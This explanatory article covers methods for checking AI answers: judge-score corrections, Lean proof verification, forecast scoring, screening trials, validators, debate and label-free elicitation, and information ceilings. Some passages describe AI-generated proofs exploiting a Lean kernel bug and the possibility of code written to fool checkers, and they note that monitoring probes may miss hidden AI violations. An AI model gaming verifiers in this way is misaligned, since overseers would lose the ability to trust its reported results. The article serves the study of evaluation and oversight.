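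A refined version, PPI++, adds back only part of the two points, depending on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. Here the best share is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 72.4%. This estimate, made with 200 human labels, is about as precise as one made with 340 human labels and no judge. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, the share is zero and the estimate is the average of the human labels.

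### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues proved that, when the items for human labelling are chosen at random and verdicts are yes-or-no, no unbiased method can do better than this refined version. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, it makes each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is about 0.42, so the limit is about 1.7.

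They also proved that the limit is at most 2 if the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the model gives correct answers. That condition is likely to hold when developers use an older model to grade a better one. Suppose the new model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge catches all 50 mistakes but also rejects 100 correct answers. The judge agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, yet two-thirds of the answers it rejects are correct. Each human label combined with the judge's grades is then worth only about 1.4 human labels used alone.

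In tests on two benchmarks, the gain stayed below twofold except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting judges give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The twofold limit doesn't apply if the judge is much better than the model it grades, or if grading is much easier than answering.

More recent work gets larger gains by using more than the judge's score. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how accuracy varies with features such as a question's difficulty or length. Besides the judge's average score, it uses the judge's comparisons of the graded model's answers with other models' answers, the graded model's stated confidence, and how much the judge's scores vary when its instructions are reworded. For questions of similar difficulty, for example, the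 method compares each signal's average on the labelled questions with its average on all such questions, then adjusts the average of the human labels for any difference. It uses the same human labels to learn how much weight to give each signal.

With 50 to 200 human labels per benchmark, this method reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 5.5 compared with using human labels alone. Using only the judge's score reduced it by a factor of 1.05. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was much stronger than the models it graded (Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B), so the result doesn't contradict the twofold limit. The gain may be smaller when the graded model is as good as the judge.

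### When the corrections fail

Both corrections depend on the labelled sample, but they fail under different conditions. Suppose researchers choose 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to label, to study both kinds of mistake. The judge from the first example accepts 95 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, so the first formula still gives 73%. But people accept 50% of this sample and the judge accepts 67.5%, so prediction-powered inference subtracts the 17.5-point difference from the judge's overall 80% and gives 62.5%. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample, or weights that correct for how the researchers chose the answers.

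The first formula fails if the judge's error rates change from one model to another. Across all six solar-cell systems, Opus without the key accepted 69.3% of correct answers and 11.1% of wrong ones. Using these rates to correct the 66.4% score it gave the database system yields (0.664 − 0.111) / (0.693 − 0.111), or 95%. The true accuracy was 52.6%, so the correction made the estimate far worse.

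The same problem can reverse a comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ with labels for each model put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

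Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, and making weaker claims if J is low or the difference is large. These checks can't guarantee a sound comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not differ clearly between them, but using one set of error rates for both models still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

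Neither correction can detect mistakes in the human labels, because both treat those labels as the truth. If people accept 5% more answers than they should, prediction-powered inference will overestimate accuracy by about 5 points, however many answers they label. Even minor choices about how to record the labels can matter. For one set of student essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, nearly half of the raters' average scores fell exactly halfway between two levels. The Decider's scores were too low by 0.46 of a level on average when those averages were rounded up, but almost exactly right on average when they were rounded down.

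## How can an answer be checked when no expert already knows it?

Every method for correcting a judge model's score needs a sample of answers that people have labelled correctly. Nobody can yet supply those labels for an unsolved problem in mathematics or a forecast about next year. People can still check such answers in four main ways, but each relies on assumptions instead of an expert's knowledge.

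| Way of checking | What people look at | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Whether a program accepts every step | The formal statement means what they intended, and the program has no bug that matters |
| Later outcomes | What happened after the model answered | The outcome reveals the truth, and it arrives soon enough to be useful |
| Indirect tests | A feature that correct answers tend to have | The feature is as good a guide on unsolved questions as on solved ones |
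| Help for weaker evaluators | Arguments or easier questions that the evaluator can judge | Good judgement on those leads to the right verdict on the hard question |

### Computer-checked proof

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, and the next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but according to Xena, the three withdrawn ones did not. If OpenAI had translated the faulty argument into Lean, Lean's kernel would have rejected the wrong step.

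Suppose a Lean file defines an even number as one that equals 2 × *k* for some whole number *k*, and the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. In the proof, the two numbers are 2 × *k* and 2 × *m*, and their sum is 2 × (*k* + *m*). Lean's kernel confirms that this equation holds and that the result fits the definition.

Now suppose the author typed 3 instead of 2 in the definition and the proof. The kernel accepts this proof too, because the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three. But the file now defines even numbers as multiples of three, and someone has to read the definition to notice the mistake.

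In some of the OpenAI manuscripts, the Lean code leaves out the main theorem. One of these presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its code proves only Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls impressive but not the headline result, so the full proof still needs another check.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, recommends stricter checks for proofs from untrusted sources. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, because code written to pass a check may exploit a flaw in the checker.

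1. Read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and compare them with the theorem in the paper.
2. Compile the code, in an isolated environment in case it does something harmful.
3. List the axioms that the proof uses. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The editor may still mark a theorem as proved if the gap is in an earlier result, but the gap will appear in the list of axioms.
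4. Run Comparator, a tool that takes the intended statement from a trusted file. According to Lean's documentation, it confirms that the submitted code proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel.

Even compiling a proof's code can be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and when the Xena post's author tried to compile it, the computer ran out of memory. The author would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

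Reading the definitions can take even more work. Many come from Mathlib, a shared library that human experts check carefully. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives this library as the main reason for using Lean. But Mathlib doesn't yet define everything needed to state advanced theorems. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

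The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures that mathematicians use to study symmetry. The company Axiom produced a computer-checked proof of the classification, but understanding the statement it proved requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had managed to prove it.

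The existence of a proof is evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If a sporadic group were defined incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so a proof wouldn't rule out that mistake.

One of the kernel's bugs came to light in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from AI. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The proof had no gaps, but it exploited the bug. In an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers say they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

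Before the fix, a specially written program could make Lean's kernel accept any statement, even with Comparator. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore helps less against code designed to fool both checkers than against accidental mistakes. A false proof of an obscure result might also have gone unnoticed for longer than a false disproof of a famous conjecture, which people were bound to examine.

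### Scoring forecasts after the event

Most questions outside mathematics and software have no formal proof, but people can check some answers by waiting for the outcome. Before anyone can score a forecast, it needs an exact definition of the event, a deadline, and a named source for settling whether the event happened. The event should also come after the model's training data ends, or the model may reproduce a known result instead of predicting it.

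Once the result is known, forecasters can use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is the same for every forecaster and comes from the event's uncertainty. The second is zero only if *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe.

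A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. But the second forecaster will get the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. It would take about 340 independent questions like this one for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. A hundred forecasts about local elections may amount to only a few independent questions if the same national swing decides most of them.

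### Measuring outcomes in breast cancer screening

In medicine, following patients over time can reveal disease that doctors missed at first. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) without AI. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

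The researchers checked the AI's results against cancers found at screening and *interval cancers*, which screening had missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. If the researchers had used a radiologist's verdict as the reference, a cancer that only the AI detected would have counted as a false alarm.

The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it aimed to, but the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

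The higher sensitivity came mostly from additional cancers found at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers and missed about 82 with AI, and found about 262 and missed about 93 without it. Because participants were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors recorded about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Many of the extra cancers found with AI would therefore probably not have appeared within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, so early treatment may help, but others might never have caused harm, and finding either kind raises sensitivity.

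*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study with a longer follow-up of 39 months, tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image, and it flagged 25% of the interval cancers. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

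These sensitivities are not comparable with the Swedish ones. A longer follow-up gives missed cancers more time to appear, which lowers measured sensitivity. The British study also compared AI alone with one radiologist, whereas the Swedish trial tested a whole screening procedure that included AI and radiologists. A developer deciding whether to install the system needs evidence about the whole procedure, because radiologists may ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one.

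Outcomes also take time. An interim analysis of the Swedish trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* covered the first 80,033 women. It reported that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, but further follow-up was needed to learn how many cancers had been missed. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026. Developers may release several new versions of their software in that time.

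### Screening answers to unsolved questions

If there is no proof and no outcome to wait for, researchers can look for signs that an answer is right or wrong. They can use consistency checks or peer prediction, or they can ask models to look for faults in each answer and pass on only the most promising answers to people.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The questions range from mathematics to identifying a half-remembered science fiction book. The team filtered about three million candidates by views and votes, then with language models, and then with human reviewers.

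The team built *validators*, procedures that use language models to reject wrong answers. One of the best starts by having a model guess the question from the answer, to check whether the answer addresses what was asked. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. At each stage, a model judges the answer three times, and a single rejection eliminates it.

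Nie and colleagues needed questions with known answers to test the validators, so they used 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam as a surrogate and hid the answer key from the validators. The best validator required two models to accept an answer. Its published scores imply these results.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 16 | 24 | 40 |
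| **Rejected** | 49 | 411 | 460 |
| **Total** | 65 | 435 | 500 |

The validator judged 85.4% of answers correctly, but a program that rejected everything would have been right 87% of the time. A more useful measure is *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The validator's precision was 40%, compared with about 13% of all answers being correct. However, it also rejected three-quarters of the correct answers.

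A model used to check test items can agree closely with people and still miss most of the faulty items. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as checkers of items in BLiMP, a test of grammar. The models agreed with the majority of human judges about 94–95% of the time, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the faulty items, while a single person caught 47%.

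Some of the surrogate exam's reference answers are wrong, so a few of the 24 answers counted as wrongly accepted may have been correct. The exam's results also may not carry over to the unsolved questions, which are harder. When Nie and colleagues ran a validator on their 500 unsolved questions, answers to 144 passed. People had checked 91 of these and found only ten correct, or 11%. Many of the rest cited references that do not exist, which the validator did not detect.

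Precision can fall this far even if a validator's error rates stay the same. On the surrogate exam, the best validator accepted 24.6% of correct answers and 5.5% of wrong ones. If only 3% of the answers to unsolved questions were correct, the same rates would give a precision of about 12%. A surrogate exam can therefore measure a validator's error rates fairly well and still give the wrong idea of how much to trust the answers the validator accepts.

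Validators were also unreliable for ranking models. On the surrogate exam, four of the five models that answered the questions were ranked first by at least one of six validators. The strongest validator agreed with the true ranking, but nobody could have known to trust it without an answer key. Nie and colleagues therefore leave the final verdicts to people, who can review answers on a public website.

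### Testing whether a solution is useful

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) judge a solution to a hard mathematics problem by whether reading it helps a model solve similar problems. They reason that a correct solution should contain a method that is useful for those problems too. They call this measure *Consequence-Based Utility*.

Let *Q* be the unsolved problem and *C* a proposed solution. People find *n* related questions, *Q*₁ to *Q*ₙ, whose answers they know. The score is

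*U*(*C*) = [*P*(*Q*₁ | *Q*, *C*) + … + *P*(*Q*ₙ | *Q*, *C*)] / *n*,

where *P*(*Q*₁ | *Q*, *C*) is the probability that a model solves *Q*₁ after reading *Q* and *C*. The researchers estimate each probability by letting the model try many times. If it solved one related question in 48 of 64 attempts and another in 16 of 64, the score would be (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. The solution with the highest score is the one most likely to be correct.

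In one example, the problem is to find a number connected with an algebraic structure called D₈, and the correct answer is 11,504. A plausible but wrong solution, which confuses two things that could be counted, gives 170. A model that follows this solution is likely to repeat the confusion on a related problem, finding the corresponding number for another structure, E₇, where its answer can be checked.

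The main test used 70 research-level problems written by university mathematicians, along with 122 related questions. Each problem had one solution by its author and nine by language models, four correct and five wrong, so picking at random would give a correct solution half the time. When GPT-OSS-120B graded the solutions as an ordinary judge, its top choice was correct 67.2% of the time. Using the same model to calculate utility raised the figure to 76.3%. Both methods used 64 attempts, so the gain did not come from extra computation.

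A gain of nine percentage points is only about six problems out of 70, but top choices improved with all four models that Son and colleagues tested, by between 2 and 14 points. Utility also scored the mathematicians' own solutions above the average wrong solution 83% of the time, compared with only 49% for GPT-OSS-120B as a judge. Experts often write tersely, and judges may favour longer, more polished solutions.

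To see what the judge had missed, the team examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge had scored above average but that were below average on utility. About 71% skipped steps that a reader would need, and 69% contained incorrect reasoning (many did both). These solutions looked convincing but gave a model little help with a related question.

However, a solution can be useful without being correct. One with the right approach and an error in its last line could still help a model with every related question. A correct solution might also help with none of them if it relies on a special feature of one problem. This way of checking answers therefore fits problems where the main difficulty is finding an approach that also works elsewhere.

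It also works only if the related questions are hard enough to need help but not so hard that help is useless. On a set of easier competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time when it acted as a judge and 85.6% of the time when it used utility, probably because it could often solve the related questions regardless of what it had read.

The main practical difficulty is finding related questions with known answers. Son and colleagues paid mathematicians about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. They also had a model write variants and kept only those on which three leading models gave the same answer. Utility still beat the judge on these, but three models can agree on a wrong answer, and the labels for the solutions also came from a judge model. Son and colleagues have not yet tested the method on problems that neither mathematicians nor models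 have solved.

### Debate and assisted evaluation

People may be able to judge an argument about a question they couldn't answer alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, in which two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides which answer is right.

Suppose two models give different sums for the same 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of the numbers. Each model gives the sum of the first half and the sum of the second half, and the judge checks that these add up to that model's total. Since the totals differ, the models' sums must differ for at least one half, so the judge has both models split that half in the same way. After ten splits, their answers differ on a single number, which the judge looks up, so a model whose answers were all correct will always win.

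Few real disputes can be divided this neatly. A long argument may contain a mistake that neither model can find, and if both models have learned the same false belief, the one arguing for the truth may make a poor case. A judge may also prefer the more persuasive model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

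Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about stories they had not read, while the debating models could read and quote them. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48% and 76%.

These judges lacked information rather than ability, and debate may help less when the question is too difficult for the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared several kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate worked better than letting the judge answer directly when only the debaters could see the text, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

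A broader kind of test, sometimes called *sandwiching*, lets non-experts get any form of help from a model, then compares their answers with those of experts, who take part only at the end. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable model while answering difficult questions. People using the model did substantially better than either the model or people alone. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of a panel of experts.

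All three experiments used models that are now several generations old and needed questions with known answers. They can show that a form of help works where experts can check the answers. To use the same help on questions no expert can answer, we also have to assume that it won't become misleading there.

### Drawing out the truth without labels

A model may contain information about whether a claim is true even if nobody can grade its answer. *Unsupervised elicitation* tries to extract this information without labels. One technique trains a probe to give confident, opposite scores to a claim and its negation. A related approach, *easy-to-hard generalisation*, trains on easy questions that people can label, such as which of two numbers is larger, and applies the result to hard ones.

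These techniques have done well in many tests, but Canavan and colleagues argue that the data in those tests often had three convenient properties. Truth was the most noticeable difference between claims, the training data contained similar numbers of true and false claims, and every question had an answer that the model could give. They built datasets that lacked each property in turn and tried a range of techniques on the open models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

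To make something other than truth stand out, the researchers took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most techniques fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation typically lowered accuracy by less than five points. The researchers also tested whether the techniques could tell which political statements were factually correct, and the labels from almost every technique matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

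A technique that looks for opposite scores cannot distinguish truth from other consistent differences between claims, such as whether they are liberal or conservative, or whether a character accepts or rejects them. If one of these other differences is more prominent in the model's calculations, the technique may find it instead of truth.

To test techniques on unbalanced training data, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. They measured how often each technique rated a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no technique scored above 0.75 except easy-to-hard generalisation, which does not use those examples. It scored 0.87 with the larger model and 0.67 with the smaller one. On mathematics problems, however, some probes trained only on wrong solutions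 did at least as well as probes trained on a balanced set.

The last dataset mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good technique would give the opinions scores near the middle. Instead, all the techniques were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, even when they were good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

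Combining several probes, or combining labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones, sometimes helped, but no technique was reliable on all of these challenges. The study left out methods that retrain the whole model, and the models had to answer without first reasoning in words. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing mathematics with political opinions was somewhat artificial.

The researchers could measure the failures only because they had kept the correct labels for the test data. Someone using such a technique to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no correct labels. The technique could be tracking something other than the truth, and its users might not find out until it had missed a serious violation.

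## Does the input contain enough information to settle the answer?

Suppose two patients have identical chest X-rays, but one has pneumonia and the other has a different disease that looks the same. A program that sees only the images must give both patients the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them. Training can teach it how often such an image means pneumonia, but not which of these two patients has it. The *information ceiling* is the highest accuracy any system could reach from a given input.

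### Entropy and the best possible accuracy

Information theory measures uncertainty in *bits*. A question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty. Four equally likely answers have two bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find the right one. If each possible answer *y* has probability *p*(*y*), the uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*).

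The *conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone has seen the input *X*:

*H*(*Y* | *X*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *H*(*Y* | *X* = *x*).

If four answers are equally likely and the input always rules out two, the entropy of the answer falls from two bits to one. This one-bit reduction is the *mutual information* between the input and the answer.

To be right as often as possible, a model should always choose the most probable answer given the input. Its accuracy is then the *Bayes accuracy*, which is the information ceiling:

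Bayes accuracy = Σ *p*(*x*) × (highest *p*(*y* | *x*) for that input).

If 60% of inputs settle the answer and 40% leave two answers equally likely, the Bayes accuracy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. The other 20% is the *Bayes error*.

Processing an input cannot add information about the answer, a rule known as the *data processing inequality*. Sharpening an X-ray, reasoning about it for longer or passing it to a second model can make the information it contains easier to use, but cannot add to that information. Looking up the patient's temperature can add information about the answer because it provides new input.

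### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality connects the remaining uncertainty with the error rate. If a question has *K* possible answers and a model is wrong with probability *e*, then

*H*(*Y* | *X*) ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*K* − 1),

where *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *e*.

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the right-hand side as the uncertainty left for someone who sees only the model's answer. That person first has to find out whether the answer is right, which accounts for *h*(*e*). If it is wrong, which happens a fraction *e* of the time, finding the right one among the others takes up to log₂(*K* − 1) more bits. Since the model's answer can't contain more information than its input, the input leaves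 at most this much uncertainty.

If there are four possible answers and the input leaves one bit of uncertainty about which is correct, then by Fano's inequality *h*(*e*) + 1.585*e* must be at least 1, where *e* is the error rate and *h* is the binary entropy function. The sum reaches 1 when *e* is about 0.19, so accuracy cannot exceed about 81%. The actual limit may be much lower, depending on how the uncertainty is spread.

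| What the input leaves open | Average uncertainty | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer has a probability of 81.1%, and the other three have 6.3% each | 1 bit | 81% |
| Half the inputs settle the answer, and half leave all four answers equally likely | 1 bit | 62.5% |
| Every input leaves two answers equally likely | 1 bit | 50% |

Anyone who knows the probabilities should therefore calculate the Bayes accuracy directly. Fano's inequality is useful when the probabilities are unknown but people can put an upper limit on how much information the input contains, though the resulting limit on accuracy may be higher than any program can reach. For example, four yes-or-no test results contain at most four bits. If a program uses them to pick one of 1,024 equally likely answers, Fano's inequality limits its accuracy to about 50%. But four results have only 16 possible combinations,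 so the program can be right for at most 16 of the 1,024 answers, or 1.6%.

### Identical inputs with different labels

The ceiling is easiest to see when a dataset contains the same input more than once. PolicyGuardBench gives a model a policy and a summary of what an AI agent did on a website, and asks whether the agent broke the policy. In their audit, Xiao and Cai grouped the records with identical instructions and inputs. They found 60 groups with conflicting labels, containing 143 of the 11,545 records, in the test set of the "strict" release, where no sequence of actions appears in both training and test data. In one pair, the policy forbids opening account pages when risk is high, and both summaries list a click on "REPORTS" and an unknown action, but one record is labeled "violation" and the other "no violation".

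A deterministic predictor always gives the same output for the same input. If a group of identical inputs has three "violation" labels and two "no violation" labels, the predictor must disagree with at least two of them. Counting the less common labels across all 60 groups gives 61 unavoidable disagreements, so no deterministic predictor can score above 99.5%. A predictor that guesses at random could have fewer disagreements by chance, but its expected number is still at least 61.

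The count is a minimum because it includes only inputs that appear word for word at least twice in the test set with different labels. A summary that appears once may be just as incomplete, but it has no second label to conflict with. The count also depends on how the benchmark's builders split the data. In the original release, which has the same records but a different test set, the minimum was only 22.

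The count also doesn't show which labels are wrong. The summary may omit an action that distinguished two episodes, in which case both labels could be right about what the agent did. Only a fuller summary would restore that action. Someone may also have mislabelled one of the records, which better labelling would fix.

A test question can also leave out a rule. The question in one LegalBench item is whether Alice, whose taxable income was $97,407 in 2017, owes $24,056 under section 1(b) of a tax statute. The reference answer is yes, but the excerpt in the prompt stops at "a tax determined in accordance with the following:", just before the rates. The full statute sets the tax at $17,544 plus 31% of income above $76,400, which comes to $24,056.17.

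A model may still answer correctly if it learned the rates in training. Training can supply general facts like these, but not Alice's income if the question omits it. A correct answer to this item may therefore show that the model remembers the law rather than that it can apply the text it was given.

### Estimating the ceiling when inputs never repeat

Most photographs and texts appear only once in a dataset, usually with a single label, so the data doesn't show how many answers would fit the same input. Researchers have several ways to estimate the highest accuracy the inputs allow, each with its own assumptions.

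| Method | What researchers do | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Best score so far | Test models on new items, since the ceiling must be at least as high as the best model's true accuracy | No answers have leaked, and the test is large enough |
| Repeated labels | Ask many people to label each item, and average the share who chose the most popular label | People's votes match the true probabilities given the same input |
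| Corrected confidence scores | Adjust confidence scores from people or models to fit known labels | The scores rank the items in the right order |
| Similar inputs | Check how often items that are close together have different labels | Close items have nearly the same probabilities, and there are enough of them |

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, used repeated labels for yes-or-no questions to estimate the Bayes error, averaging the share of people who chose the less popular answer to each question. The estimate requires only the votes, so a hospital could make it without sharing patients' records.

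With few labels, the method makes the ceiling look too high. If an item is truly 50–50 and three people label it, they will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The average minority share is 0.75 × 1/3 = 25%, half the true error of 50%. More labels reduce this bias. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) showed in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the bias was below 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each.

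Those labels had another problem, because the annotators saw shrunken photographs, while the original labels came from searches for full-sized ones. The minimum error estimated from the annotators' disagreement was higher than the 0.05% error that a real model had achieved. Ishida and colleagues had suggested that such models might have reached the limit for this dataset. Ushio and colleagues attribute the high estimate to the mismatch in labelling, which made the task look harder than it was.

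Repeated labels also measure the information people can recover from an input, which may be less than the input contains. In the British breast screening study, Google's system flagged a quarter of the cancers that screening had missed, so some of those images probably contained information that the radiologists hadn't used.

Ushio and colleagues' solution needs a rough confidence score and one reliable label for each item. It sorts the items by score, then finds the probabilities that best fit the labels without ever decreasing as the score rises. This works if the scores rank the items correctly, even if they are too high or too low. Probabilities that are right only on average can still give the wrong minimum error. If half of a set of clear photographs show cats and half show dogs, giving every photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat is right on average, but it implies a minimum error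 of 50% when the true minimum is zero.

Comparing similar inputs takes a lot of data. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested several methods on simulated data whose Bayes error they knew. The most accurate method used each item's nearest neighbours. It still needed at least 1,000 examples per class to bring the 95% range of its estimates below five percentage points, and 2,500 when each example had just four features. Researchers can first summarise a photograph's thousands of pixels in a few features, but this may discard information and make the accuracy ceiling look too low.

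The choice of statistical method can also decide the conclusion. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied GoEmotions, a dataset of texts each labelled for emotion by an average of only 3.4 people. Estimates of the share of one classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. The lowest estimate implies that most of the errors were fixable, while the highest implies that the classifier had done better than the best possible performance, which is impossible. The only claim that held under every method was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable when predicting the label of a randomly chosen annotator.

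### What does a score above the ceiling mean?

A model can score above the ceiling by luck on a small test. If the input leaves two answers equally likely on each of 100 questions, the expected score is 50% with a standard error of 5 points, so luck could plausibly explain a score of 57% but not 80%.

When luck is an unlikely explanation, the estimate may be wrong, as it was for the shrunken photographs, or the estimate and the score may use different references. For example, a ceiling for matching a random annotator doesn't apply to a score for matching the majority. Otherwise, the model had information that the estimate left out, perhaps from a cue in the input that the testers overlooked or from answers that leaked into the training data.

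In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a description of a software problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a good programmer could fix the problem and still fail the tests.

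Even so, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, and OpenAI traced this to knowledge of the release notes. When OpenAI looked for leaks more widely, it got models from three companies to reproduce details of some official solutions.

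However, a count of faulty questions is not enough to set a ceiling on scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, yet the best score on its public tasks had reached 80.3%. That score doesn't prove a leak, because some broken tasks have overly lenient tests that let incomplete solutions pass, and a model may also guess an unstated requirement correctly.

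### What should a model do with an underdetermined question?

If the input leaves two answers equally likely, a model that states one of them as fact is overconfident, even if that answer matches the reference. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, accepts a request for the missing detail, a statement that the question is unclear, or a response that covers the possible answers. Asking is usually best if the user can reply. A user who has to decide immediately may get more help from probabilities, and if the model has no basis for those, it should state what information is missing.

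Ordinary accuracy scoring discourages all of these responses, because a model that abstains gives up any chance of earning a point. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and an abstention scores zero. A model that is right with probability *p* should answer only if *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With no penalty it should always guess, but with a penalty of three points it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

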